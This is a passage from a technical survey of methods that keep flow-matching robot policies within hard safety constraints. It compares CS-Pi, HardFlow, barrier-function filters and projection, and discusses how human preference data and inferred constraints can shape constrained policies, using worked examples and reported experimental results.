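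Finally, the method needs an allowed pose to start from. It samples poses near the arm's current one, discards any that fail the check, and repeats an accepted pose across the chunk. If the arm is already in a forbidden position, there may be no allowed pose nearby. Even from an allowed pose, the safeguard can only shorten a step, so the policy must still find a way around obstacles.

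## Constraints added after a policy has been trained

ActSafeGuard and PolyFlow train a policy with its constraints already in place. But often a constraint appears only after the robot is deployed, such as having to avoid a wine glass next to the drawer it is opening. Retraining the policy for every new object is impractical, so the robot has to enforce the constraint while it generates an action.

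An allowed action may still be useless. For example, moving the gripper away from the glass can also move it away from the drawer handle. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) therefore looks for allowed actions that are also *plausible*, meaning that the policy as trained would be likely to produce them. This helps because the policy learned from its demonstrations how to do the task smoothly, and a formula for the obstacle doesn't include that information.

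### A glass on the left

Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a post. It passes on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. Let a be the gripper's sideways position as it passes the post, in units of 10 cm. The policy produces values of a around −1.2 and 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.18 on each side. The gripper would hit the post if a were between −0.3 and 0.3. After training, someone puts a glass on the left, which the gripper would hit if a were between −1.75 and −0.65. The path on the right is still free.

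Rejection sampling redraws until an action is allowed, which takes two draws on average here. Every action it returns is plausible, but it needs more draws when allowed actions are rare.

A single projection at the end takes much less computation. It leaves draws on the right unchanged and moves a draw of −1.1 to −0.65, the nearest edge of the glass. The gripper then squeezes between the glass and the post, where no demonstration went. Under the policy, −0.65 is about 90 times less likely than −1.1.

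### Why the average of two paths can hit the obstacle

The most common method is *gradient guidance*, which uses a penalty L that rises as the gripper gets closer to an obstacle, and shifts each sampling step in the direction that lowers L. L is meant for finished actions, but at sampling time τ there is only a noisy action x, so guidance evaluates L at m, the average of all the finished actions that x could become. Rearranging the flow-matching formula for the velocity v gives m = x + (1 − τ)v.

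Early in sampling, the gripper could still pass the post on either side, so m is close to 0, the middle of the post. The gradient there comes from a collision that wouldn't happen on either path, and it contains no information about the glass. Once the sample is heading left, m is near −1.2, the middle of the glass. Both edges of the glass are then about equally far away, and the policy's velocity keeps pulling the sample back between them.

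A better correction would average the gradient of the cost L over the possible actions, instead of evaluating it at the average action. The two agree when L is quadratic. Otherwise, the difference can grow with the variance of the possible actions and with how quickly the curvature of L changes. Sharpening the cost to match a hard constraint more closely therefore makes guidance less reliable.

The problem also arises without obstacles. Bhattacharya and colleagues give two sets of joint angles for a seven-joint arm that put the gripper in the same place to within 0.02 mm. Averaging the two sets puts the gripper 31 cm from that place.

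### Barriers at every step

A *control barrier function* b(x) is positive inside the allowed set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At each sampling step, a barrier method replaces the policy's velocity v with the velocity u that

minimises ‖u − v‖², subject to ∇b(x)ᵀu + εb(x) ≥ 0.

The term ∇b(x)ᵀu is the rate at which b changes. Inside the allowed set, the condition lets b fall only slowly as it nears zero, so the sample never crosses the edge. Outside, where b is negative, it must rise. Enforcing the condition projects the velocity, rather than the finished action, onto one side of a line.

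*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for diffusion planners, which also turn noise into a path step by step. In its maze test, the remaining violations were no larger than rounding errors. Solving the optimisation problem raised the time per step from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds.

In the example, a sample that starts at −0.5 moves toward −1.2 but stops at −0.65, the edge of the glass. When a path has many waypoints, some can get stuck at an obstacle while the others move on, which leaves a jump in the path. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. Two of their three variants address it by loosening the constraint early in sampling and tightening it later.

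*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) splits sampling into two phases, since the robot never executes the intermediate samples. The first phase generates a path with no constraint, often in a single step. The second corrects this path with a barrier while the policy's own velocity decreases to zero.

SafeFlowMatcher's barrier condition also brings the sample into the allowed set in finite time. Suppose the first phase returns −1.1, which is 0.45 from the edge of the glass. If the violation shrinks at a rate of ε times its size, with ε = 2, a violation of 0.061 remains at the end of sampling. SafeFlowMatcher instead uses a rate of ε times the violation raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5 and the same ε, the violation reaches zero 67% of the way through sampling.

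In 100 maze runs, SafeFlowMatcher produced no local traps, while SafeDiffuser's three variants had traps in 69% to 100% of runs. In the glass example, however, SafeFlowMatcher moves −1.1 to −0.65, as projection does, and has no mechanism for trying the path on the right.

### Steering towards an allowed end point

Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, treat sampling as a trajectory that has to end in the allowed set but can go anywhere before that. At each step, HardFlow computes the average end point m and finds the allowed end point y that minimises

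C(y) + (λτ²/2h)‖y − m‖².

Here C is an optional cost for the task, such as the distance to a target, h is the step length and λ sets how strongly y should stay near m. HardFlow then mixes noise back in, so the next sample is τy + (1 − τ)w, where w is the policy's estimate of the noise in the current sample. At the last step τ = 1, so the sample is y itself, which is allowed. This guarantee holds only if the solver finds an allowed y every time, which isn't certain when the allowed set isn't convex.

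HardFlow relies on the same average m that causes errors in guidance, so Li, Alim and Azizan begin correcting only after the first half of the sampling steps, when m is more accurate. In the glass example, a sample may already be moving left by then. The nearest allowed end point is again −0.65, so the sample would probably stay on the left unless the task cost favoured the right.

They tested HardFlow on a simulated arm that weaves between six pillars, with extra obstacles that weren't in the demonstrations. It avoided collisions in all 50 trials. Projection in the second half of the sampling steps avoided them in 76% of trials, projection at every step in 46%, guidance in 18% and the uncorrected policy in 6%. HardFlow took 0.19 seconds per plan, compared with 0.06 for the uncorrected policy. (Fifty trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 6%.)

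Two variations on this test show that plausibility matters for safety as well as for finishing the task. One optimised the policy's finished plan for the task cost under the constraints, with nothing to keep it near the original. Every plan satisfied the constraints, but only 4% of trials were free of collisions, because the robot couldn't follow the plans. The other set λ to zero within HardFlow, which lowered the collision-free rate from 100% to 10%. Any λ from half to ten times the default kept the rate at 100%.

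### CS-Pi: draw, project, add noise, run again

CS-Pi combines projection with rejection. It uses the projected action as a starting point for another draw instead of executing it:

1. Draw an action from the policy.
2. Project it onto the allowed set, and let δ be the distance it moves.
3. If δ is below a small tolerance, return the draw from step 1 or step 5.
4. Otherwise, mix the projected action with fresh Gaussian noise, using weights n and 1 − n.
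5. Run the unmodified policy from τ = n to τ = 1 to get a new draw, and go back to step 2.

The weight is

n = k/(k + δ),

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large correction gives a small n, so the policy starts again from a noisier point and has more freedom to find a different path. After a small correction, n is close to 1 and the next draw stays near the projected action. As k approaches 0, so does n, and the method becomes rejection sampling. As k grows without limit, n approaches 1 and the method becomes projection.

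In the example, let k = 0.5. A draw of −1.1 projects to −0.65, so δ = 0.45 and n = 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. The policy restarts from

0.526 × (−0.65) + 0.474ε = −0.342 + 0.474ε,

where ε is a standard Gaussian. By symmetry, a perfectly trained policy sends every point to the right of 0 to the path on the right. That requires ε to be above 0.72, which has a probability of 24%. If the new draw lands in the glass again, the loop repeats.

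The chance of switching sides depends heavily on k. With k = 0.05 it is 47%, almost the same as for a fresh draw. With k = 5 it is practically zero, and successive draws move gradually towards the edge at −0.65, much as projection would move them. Running the policy again doesn't make an action plausible if there is too little noise for the action to switch sides.

Bhattacharya and colleagues show that, under ideal resampling, the next draw follows the policy's distribution multiplied by a Gaussian window of width δ/k. They don't prove that the loop converges.

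Another test used a two-dimensional version of the left-or-right problem, without the post. Of 500 initial draws, 241 landed on the blocked side. CS-Pi moved 86% of these to the free side and exact rejection sampling moved 93%, with about the same amount of computation. Projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher with its published settings moved none. Every method returned an allowed action each time, so counting violations alone would have shown no difference between them.

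### Soft preferences and the order of operations

Some requests made at deployment are preferences, such as keeping a full cup upright, and have no boundary to project onto. For a preference with cost L, CS-Pi replaces the projection with a *proximal step*, which moves a draw a to the action a′ that minimises

L(a′) + ‖a′ − a‖²/(2β).

A larger β gives the preference more weight relative to staying near the draw. For example, suppose the preferred gripper height is 0.7, so L = (a′ − 0.7)². With β = 1, the proximal step moves a draw of 0.4 to (2 × 0.7 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6.

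When there is also a hard constraint, CS-Pi applies the proximal step and the projection one after the other, and whichever comes last takes priority. If the height must not exceed 0.5, the proximal step moves 0.4 to 0.6 and the projection then lowers it to 0.5. In the opposite order, the projection leaves 0.4 unchanged and the proximal step moves it to 0.6, which breaks the limit. Guidance has to add the preference and the constraint into one weighted cost, so a strong enough preference can outweigh the constraint.

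Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this on a point that moves among obstacles in a plane and should preferably stay near height 0.7. CS-Pi met both requirements on every run with k at 30 or more, and on none with k at 20 or less. No guidance setting met both. A high k helps here because it keeps each new draw close to the result of the proximal step.

In a harder test, a seven-joint arm had to reach a target while holding its gripper in a preferred orientation. CS-Pi did both in 66% of 90 runs, compared with 7% for guidance at its best setting, and still reached the target as often as the original policy. However, the arm moved less smoothly, with peak joint acceleration about 14 times higher.

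### The shelf and the apple

The main simulated test used a seven-joint arm that picks a small cube from a shelf and places it on a table. The policy learned the task without obstacles and was then tested on 30 tasks in each of five obstacle arrangements. A run counts as a safe success if the arm places the cube without colliding. Trust Sampling, in the table below, is a form of guidance that limits the number of correction steps according to how reliable the average m is.

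| | Safe success | Collisions | Policy-network calls | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3% | 80% | 240 | 5 s |
| Gradient guidance | 32% | 1% | 240 | 22 s |
| Trust Sampling | 53% | 12% | 1,104 | 90 s |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 35% | 39% | 8,745 | not reported |
| Projection | 55% | 6% | 240 | 49 s |
| SafeDiffuser | 13% | 19% | 240 | 164 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45% | 8% | 432 | 167 s |
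| CS-Pi | 81% | 3% | 271 | 76 s |

Guidance had the fewest collisions but placed the cube in only 32% of runs, because it moved the arm away from both the obstacles and the cube. CS-Pi's lead over projection also comes mostly from finishing the task more often, since projection already avoided collisions in 94% of runs.

The 81% is probably a little high. Four further evaluations with the same k averaged 76%, which is still about 20 points above projection. The claim that CS-Pi's actions are more plausible than the original policy's own is weaker. CS-Pi has the higher mean log-likelihood (18.0 against 15.0), but its median is 9.7, compared with 10.0 for the original policy and 8.5 for projection, so a few very likely actions must account for the higher mean.

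CS-Pi also doesn't seem to switch between paths much in this test. With k = 50, the first restart has n = 0.994, so the policy starts again from an action with hardly any noise. The gain over projection probably comes from the policy repairing each projected action slightly, several times in a row.

Bhattacharya and colleagues then ran a version of π0.5 on a real arm, with no further training. The robot had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate without touching other objects, in two layouts with ten trials each. CS-Pi succeeded in 55% of trials, projection in 40%, guidance in 25%, Trust Sampling in 20% and the original policy in 10%. The difference between CS-Pi and projection is only three successes (11 against 8), which could easily be chance. About 74% of the action chunks needed no correction. CS-Pi took 0.143 seconds per step, compared with 0.099 for projection.

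### When the loop runs out of iterations

CS-Pi caps its iterations, at five in the shelf and real-arm experiments. If no draw has passed the check by then, it can project the last draw and execute the result. Without this projection, the robot executes the last draw even though it may break the constraint.

In the shelf test, the loop reached the cap in 15% of planning steps, and leaving out the final projection lowered safe success from 81% to 74%. In another test, where an arm moved between 16 spheres, the loop reached the cap in 47% of tasks, and leaving out the projection lowered safe success from 92% to 70%. The hard guarantee therefore comes from the projection, as it does in FlowPG and CV-Flow, and the loop makes the robot less likely to need the projection.

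Even the final projection can leave a constraint violated if its solver returns only an approximate answer. This happened on the real arm, where the loop reached the cap for about 5% of chunks. After projection, these chunks still overlapped an obstacle by a median of 9.7 mm and were much less plausible than the others. If the policy almost never produces an allowed action, no sampler can find one that is both allowed and plausible. The robot could treat a δ that stops shrinking between iterations as a warning sign, and stop and ask for help.

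### CS-Pi and HardFlow

Nobody has yet compared CS-Pi with HardFlow directly. HardFlow's 100% is the share of trials without a collision, while CS-Pi's 81% counts only collision-free trials in which the arm also finished a pick-and-place task. HardFlow also used a task cost that rewarded progress towards the target and a model of the robot's dynamics fitted to the training data, whereas CS-Pi needs only a way to project onto the allowed set.

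SafeFlowMatcher appears in both sets of experiments, but beating it on one task is weak evidence that a method would beat it on another, because barrier methods depend heavily on their settings and on the shape of the obstacles. In Li, Alim and Azizan's tests, SafeFlowMatcher avoided collisions in every maze trial, 45% of the shelf trials and none of the arm trials.

HardFlow seems the better choice when a designer can write down the dynamics and the goal. For a large pretrained policy whose skill exists only in its weights, CS-Pi requires the designer to specify less. A single projection is still a reasonable first attempt if corrections are rare and small.

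### When the filter itself changes what the policy sees

These methods all check one action, or one chunk of actions, at a time, but each correction also changes where the robot is when the policy next acts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed the effects of this in *VLSA*, where they attached a barrier filter called AEGIS to π0.5.

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to pick the most critical obstacle in the camera image. It encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and computes the distance h between them. It then finds the action closest to the policy's that keeps h from shrinking faster than 10h per second. Finding this action takes 0.36 ms because there is only one linear constraint. The guarantee against collisions covers the gripper but not the rest of the arm, and it assumes both ellipsoids are correct.

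Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. With full control of the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17% to 69%, and the share with a completed task from 58% to 68%. Task completion rose partly because the robot avoided knocking over objects that would then have blocked the target.

On the longest tasks, though, the success rate fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues report that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table. The policy then behaved erratically and didn't return to the goal. They call this a safety-induced *distribution shift*, meaning that the filter itself makes the conditions of use differ from those of training. They didn't measure how many failures this caused. It may not explain the whole drop, since success on the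 same tasks rose from 36% to 44% when the gripper could move but not turn.

Plausible actions should reduce this kind of shift, because they resemble what the demonstrators did. But the CS-Pi experiments measure only how likely actions are given the robot's current state. A policy can assign a high likelihood to an action in a state unlike any it was trained on, so these figures don't show whether CS-Pi keeps the robot in familiar states. Hu and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations from the positions that the filter tends to create, which would require retraining the policy.

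## Putting human preferences into a constrained policy

What the demonstrators did isn't always what people want. A delivery robot may pass pedestrians exactly as its human drivers did and still come too close for the pedestrians' liking. Human preferences can supply this missing information in three ways:

- They can rank the actions inside the allowed set, such as passing on the left or on the right.
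- They can decide which constraint gives way when no action satisfies all of them.
- They can define the allowed set itself, for example when people label behaviour as safe or unsafe.

Ranking allowed actions leaves the hard guarantee intact. If preferences define the set, the guarantee is only as good as the judgments behind it.

### From comparisons to a reward

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, point out that people can more easily say which of two drives is safer than give one drive a precise safety score. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such comparisons into numbers. It gives each action a reward r(s, a) and assumes that a person prefers action a to action b with probability

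P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + exp(r(s, b))).

The probability that the person picks a depends only on how much a's reward exceeds the other option's. It is 50% if the difference is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Training adjusts a network r to make the recorded answers as likely as possible.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore show which action is better and by how much, but not the minimum reward an action needs to be acceptable.

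### The preference-weighted policy

Let π₀ be the policy before it learns any preferences. The usual aim is to raise the average reward without moving far from π₀, so training maximises

E[r(s, a)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. If the policy may only choose actions from C(s), the best solution is

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s) for a in C(s), and 0 elsewhere,

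where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are three actions with π₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), r = (2, 1, 0) and β = 1. Without a constraint, their weights are 0.5e² = 3.69, 0.3e = 0.82 and 0.2, which gives probabilities of 78%, 17% and 4%. If the first action is forbidden, its weight becomes zero, and the other two rise to 80% and 20% while keeping the same ratio to each other.

No reward, however large, can make the constrained policy take the forbidden action, but a large enough reward can overcome a penalty. Subtracting 5.9 from the first action's reward cuts its probability to 1%. If people later like that action more and its reward rises from 2 to 5, the policy takes it 17% of the time despite the same penalty.

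The resulting policy also depends on how the designer enforces the constraint. Rejection sampling from the unconstrained policy gives probabilities of exactly 0.80 and 0.20, after 4.6 draws on average. Projection replaces the forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. If that is the third action, which people like least, its probability rises from 4% to 83%. Adding a projection to a policy that has already learned people's preferences can therefore reverse them.

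### Training on preferences through an invertible map

For continuous actions, Z(s) is an integral that usually has no closed form. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from language-model training, avoids computing it. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + β log Z(s), and the last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Training then minimises

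−log σ(β [log(π(a⁺|s)/π₀(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s)/π₀(a⁻|s))]),

where σ is the sigmoid function, a⁺ is the preferred action and a⁻ is the rejected one.

DPO fits well with an invertible map into the allowed set, such as the gauge map. Let the policy draw a latent action z from a density μ, and let a fixed map f turn z into the action. The log-density of the action contains the log-determinant of f, but π₀ uses the same map, so the two determinants cancel:

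log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = log(μ(z|s)/μ₀(z|s)).

A designer can therefore train on preferences entirely in latent space. Training never changes f, so every action stays in C(s) throughout. This method can't use comparisons that include a forbidden action, because no latent action corresponds to one, but a separate reward model can still learn from such comparisons. A designer who uses a projection layer can't train entirely in latent space, because the density of the executed actions isn't finite on the boundary.

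Three published methods also combine flows with preferences, but none of them enforces a hard constraint.

### Learning a density from rankings

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, use a flow to represent an expert's beliefs as a probability density p. They learn p by asking the expert to rank a few alternatives by how probable they seem, and they assume the expert ranks each alternative x by log p(x) plus random noise. In a policy, the learned density could serve as π₀.

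Training the flow only to explain the rankings tends to fail, because a ranking says nothing about the density away from the alternatives it compares. The flow may collapse its probability onto a few points or push it into regions without data. Mikkola and colleagues prevent this by maximising

log-likelihood of the rankings + Σ log p(x) over the top-ranked alternatives.

A density near zero at any winner makes the second term very negative, so the flow can't collapse onto a few of them. Since the total probability is 1, leaving much of it in empty regions would lower the density at the winners. The justification is that, if the alternatives are spread evenly and the expert chooses among a very large number of them, the winner is close to a random sample from p. With only a few alternatives, the winners are more spread out than p, so the estimate can be too wide.

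The main tests used 100 rankings per dimension, each of five alternatives, so a 20-dimensional density required 2,000 rankings. On that density, the flow's error was 4.6, compared with 11.1 for a model that gave each coordinate its own Gaussian. The error is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to match the true density. Comparisons of pairs carry less information than rankings of five, and in a two-dimensional test with 100 questions, the error was 0.70 with pairs and 0.17 with rankings of five.

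No people took part in these experiments. Most of the experts were simulated, and in one test a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave 220 rankings of possible housing data. A later paper, *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025), replaces the flow with a diffusion model that needs only pairwise comparisons, hundreds to thousands of them. The method assumes that the noise in the expert's answers is known. Without noise, the answers would give only an order, so an expert with density p would rank everything exactly like one whose density is proportional to p².

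The learned flow gives some probability even to alternatives that came last in every ranking. To use it in a constrained policy, a designer would have to add a map into the allowed set, a projection, or a rejection step.

### A flow from worse to better actions

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) introduces a flow that improves a policy's outputs without changing the policy itself. The training data are pairs of a rejected output y⁻ and a preferred output y⁺. The flow learns the velocity y⁺ − y⁻ along the straight line from y⁻ to y⁺, as ordinary flow matching does from noise to a demonstration. At inference, the policy produces an action sequence and the flow moves it towards what people prefer.

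The ideal result of this training gives each output y the probability

2 π₀(y) W(y),

where W(y) is the chance that a person prefers y to a random output of the original policy. In the three-action example without a constraint, this changes the probabilities from 50%, 30% and 20% to 65%, 26% and 10%. Since W can't exceed 1, no output can more than double its probability in one round.

This limit guards against a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model. If an output wins all of its few comparisons, the fitted reward difference grows without bound, and β no longer keeps the policy close to π₀. Several rounds of flow matching can still concentrate the policy on the most preferred outputs.

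On 12 datasets from simulated robots, the average score was 63.1, compared with 62.5 for DPO and 60.0 for the original policy. The gain over DPO was small, and there was little or no gain when the original policy was already close to expert level. A script that always chose the option with the higher reward replaced human judges.

Even if both outputs in every training pair are allowed, errors in the learned velocity can move an action outside the allowed set. A projection has to come after the flow, because the flow could undo an earlier projection. For convex sets, ActSafeGuard's shortened steps would be another option. They need an allowed starting point, which a policy that already satisfies the constraint would provide. Neither paper tests this combination.

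### FlowPilot

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowPilot, a flow-matching policy for sidewalk robots with a single camera. The policy scores a set of typical paths, called anchors, then refines them with a flow. It learned from large public datasets and 300 hours of driving by human operators, who controlled 281 robots remotely.

The preference data come from an operator who watches the robot and takes over when it does something unsafe or inappropriate. The operator's correction becomes the preferred action, and the policy's plan becomes the rejected one. The dataset that He and colleagues collected this way on real sidewalks has about 13,000 frames, or only about 11 minutes at 20 frames per second.

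Training uses a DPO-like loss to raise the score of the preferred anchor relative to the rejected one. The flow also learns to reproduce the correction, but not to avoid the rejected path, because pushing away from one path could also damage good paths nearby.

On 2.8 km of real routes, preference training cut the share of distance driven under human control from 2.0% to 1.2% and interventions per unit of distance by 52%. The results are less reassuring in simulation, where a path planner supplied the corrections and each setting had 300 trials on a 20-metre stretch of sidewalk. The two modified robots differ from the standard one in their cameras and dynamics.

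| | Success | Collision | Left the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robot, before | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| Standard robot, after | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| First modified robot, before | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| First modified robot, after | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Second modified robot, before | 24% | 21% | 1% |
| Second modified robot, after | 35% | 49% | 16% |

After preference training, all three robots reached the goal more often, but they also left the sidewalk more often. The second modified robot also had more than twice as many collisions. It had probably run out of time in about half of its earlier trials, so it may have moved more under the new policy, which gave it more chances to reach the goal and to crash. A hard constraint on the sidewalk's edge would have kept the robots on the sidewalk, if they could locate the edge reliably.

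### Choosing within an expert's limits

Dance and Choi (2020) describe a navigation system that combines preferences with hard limits. Seven numbers control how the robot behaves. Four set its maximum speeds and accelerations for driving and turning, and the policy's outputs are scaled so that they can't exceed these limits. The other three affect parts of the reward, such as the penalty for an emergency stop, so they remain soft preferences.

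A robotics expert sets a lower and an upper bound for each of the seven numbers, and people's preferences determine the values within those bounds. The policy takes the numbers as input, so a new preference changes the robot's behaviour without retraining. A Bradley–Terry model with a neural network predicts which settings people will like and selects the next pair to show them.

Five people each answered 20 questions for a robot serving drinks in a café. They then compared videos of the chosen settings with videos of random settings within the expert's bounds, and preferred the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs. The test was small, and random settings are a weak baseline that the expert's own best guess would probably beat too. The 100 answers were enough because people had to choose only seven numbers, and a wrong choice could not take the robot beyond the expert's speed limits.

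### When two constraints conflict

Suppose a robot must pass through a 60 cm gap between a person and a vase while staying 50 cm from the person and 30 cm from the vase. No path satisfies both limits, so the robot must fall short by 20 cm in total. People's preferences can determine how to divide this shortfall.

If the person has strict priority, the layer first minimises the violation of the person's limit, then that of the vase's, so the robot passes 50 cm from the person and 10 cm from the vase. If the layer instead minimises the sum of squared violations, with nine times as much weight on the person, the robot passes at 48 cm and 12 cm. With squared violations, any finite weight leaves the robot less than 50 cm from the person. Unsquared violations would keep the full 50 cm here, but might not if a small violation of the person's limit greatly reduced the violation of the vase's.

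The order of steps sets the priority in CS-Pi and in a chain of squashing maps. A chain applies that priority even when there is no conflict, so it is better to use people's ranking only after a solver has found that the allowed set is empty.

A group of people may not produce a ranking. If three people rank three constraints as ABC, BCA and CAB, two people put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A. Somebody then has to choose the order, because more comparisons from the same people won't settle it.

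### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Some limits are hard to write down, such as how close a robot may come to a stranger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this field as inferring, from demonstrations, the implicit constraints that experts follow. A typical method trains a policy to maximise a known reward and compares its behaviour with the experts'. If the policy gets more reward by taking a shortcut that no expert ever takes, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

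Demonstrations give little evidence about behaviour that nobody had a reason to try. If the experts never used a certain torque, it may be forbidden, or it may have been useless for their task. Many different constraints can therefore explain the same data. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes estimating a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single one. A cautious designer could then allow only the actions that nearly all the likely constraints permit, though this still fails if the true constraint isn't among them.

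Examples support a hard guarantee in one case, when the allowed set is convex and every example is truly allowed. The smallest convex region around the examples then lies entirely inside the true set, and a projection layer or gauge map can keep the policy inside that region. For fifty random examples from the Reacher disc, the region would cover about three quarters of the disc on average. One wrongly labelled example can break the guarantee.

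### PreSa

PreSa, introduced in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025), learns from pairs of recorded behaviours. For each pair, a person says which behaviour does the task better and labels each one safe or unsafe. The labels separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, which comparisons alone cannot do.

PreSa fits the comparisons with a loss like that of DPO, summed over the steps of each recording. For safety, it gives each recording a score that measures how much more likely the new policy is than the original one to take the recorded actions. Safe recordings should score above average and unsafe ones below. A sigmoid turns this into a probability of classifying the recording correctly, and the constraint is

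average probability of a correct classification ≥ δ,

with δ set to 0.9 or 0.95. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it during training.

This constraint applies to an average over recordings, so it is not a hard constraint, and nothing checks an action before the robot executes it. Gong and colleagues prove that the average on a large dataset is close to the true average, and conclude that the policy will probably remain safe in use. But their proof assumes that new recordings come from the same source as the old ones, and the learned policy may visit different states.

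In simulation, a script used known rewards and costs to generate the answers for 10,000 pairs. PreSa kept the average cost under its limit on 31 of 38 tasks. On a task where a hopping robot had a speed limit, the cost was almost six times its cost limit.

On one group of eight tasks, the average cost was twice the limit with 100 pairs, 1.09 times with 500 and 0.84 times with 2,000. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, flipping 20% of the safety labels raised the cost from 0.72 to 1.2 times the limit.

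Gong and colleagues also collected real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. People judged 85% of PreSa's drives to be safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single question about overall quality. The difference is about five drives in 60, so it may be due to chance. The 15% of PreSa's drives that people judged unsafe may matter more, because that rate is far above what a hard constraint allows.

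### PREFINE

PREFINE, a method from Verma and colleagues, makes an existing policy safer with much less data. It uses 100 preferred and 20 rejected recordings, labelled by a cost threshold rather than by people. DPO needs two actions in the same state, but the recordings rarely contain such pairs. PREFINE therefore pairs each recorded action with one drawn from the current policy, and treats the recorded action as preferred if it is safe and rejected if it is unsafe. Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, since the policy's action may be safer than the recorded safe one. PREFINE also adds an imitation term that keeps the policy close to the safe recordings.

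The limit applies to the expected cost of a whole episode, so this isn't a hard constraint either. Before PREFINE, the policies exceeded their limits on all 12 test tasks, by factors of 1.9 to 9.8. Afterwards, they exceeded the limit on only one, by 23%. Training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than 10 for two of the alternatives. Some policies lost a lot of reward. In a task where a ball has to move fast, reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

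PREFINE and PreSa could still be useful in front of a projection layer, which would then have fewer violations to correct.

### Why comparisons can't establish a hard constraint

Suppose people compare an option with an alternative in 50 independent trials and never prefer the option. If they prefer it with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 5% when p = 0.058, so at 95% confidence people may prefer the option up to about 6% of the time. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials in which no one prefers the option, and no finite number of trials lowers it to zero.

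In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 5.8% corresponds to a reward difference of −2.8. If π₀ gives both options the same probability and β = 1, the preference-weighted policy picks the disliked option in 58 of every 1,000 steps. To forbid the option, someone has to remove it from C(s), and the comparisons don't determine whether they should.

Even a million trials wouldn't show that the option is forbidden, because comparisons don't measure whether an option is allowed. The slower of two safe routes can lose every comparison, and an illegal option can win every one. Yes-or-no safety labels address this directly, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The trials also cover only the sampled states and people, whereas a hard constraint has to hold in every state.

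### Who sets the limit

Learned constraints depend on whose answers they are learned from. In FlowPilot, the operators, rather than the pedestrians the robot passes, decide what counts as inappropriate. In Dance and Choi's café, an expert sets the bounds and the participants choose within them. This division makes sense if the expert knows what is dangerous and the participants know what is pleasant, but it works less well when the expert's bounds already contain a judgment about comfort that the participants would dispute.

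Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the people strongly prefer to be passed on the left and half on the right, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers gives both sides the same reward. The policy then treats the choice as unimportant, although everyone cares about it. Dance and Choi suggest accounting for differences between participants as a possible improvement.

Disagreement between people is harder to handle in a hard constraint, because the constraint either allows an action or doesn't. Suppose five people want a robot to stay at least 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 metres away. A limit of 1.5 metres satisfies everyone but may leave the robot no way past them on a narrow sidewalk. The median, 0.8 metres, lets the robot come closer than two of them want. If 20 people each reject 20% of actions, independently of one another, only about 1% of actions are acceptable to all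 of them.

### The case for leaving preferences soft

These problems are a good reason to keep most preferences soft. The robot can override a soft preference when a child runs into its path, or when following the preference would leave no allowed action. Errors in soft preferences are also easier to correct, because the policy may still occasionally try an action that was wrongly given a low reward and collect new feedback. The robot never executes an action that a hard constraint wrongly forbids, so it can't discover the error from its own experience.

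A strong enough reward can outweigh any soft preference, and some preferences should never be outweighed. If a patient doesn't want a robot in the bathroom, the robot should treat that as a hard constraint. The patient can state this preference directly and an engineer can mark the room on a map, so there is no need to infer it from comparisons. It makes sense to turn a preference into a hard constraint when the person entitled to set the limit can state it in terms the robot can measure, and would want it to hold whatever the reward. Comparisons are better suited to choosing among the actions that the constraints allow.

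## Unfamiliar inputs and misestimated constraints

A patient can easily state that a robot must stay out of the bathroom, but the robot has to obey in situations that never came up in training. Calling a constrained policy safe in such situations can mean three things:

- The executed action lies in the allowed set that the layer computes, whatever the input.
- The computed set is the true one.
- The action is still useful.

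A method can guarantee that a policy satisfies the constraint it is given without guaranteeing that the constraint is correct or that the policy completes its task. Suppose a delivery robot must stay out of a bathroom. If its estimate of its own position is off by a metre, even a perfect projection layer will keep it out of an area shifted one metre from the real bathroom. A robot that stands in the corridor all day also satisfies the constraint, but makes no deliveries.

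### Formulas and trained maps

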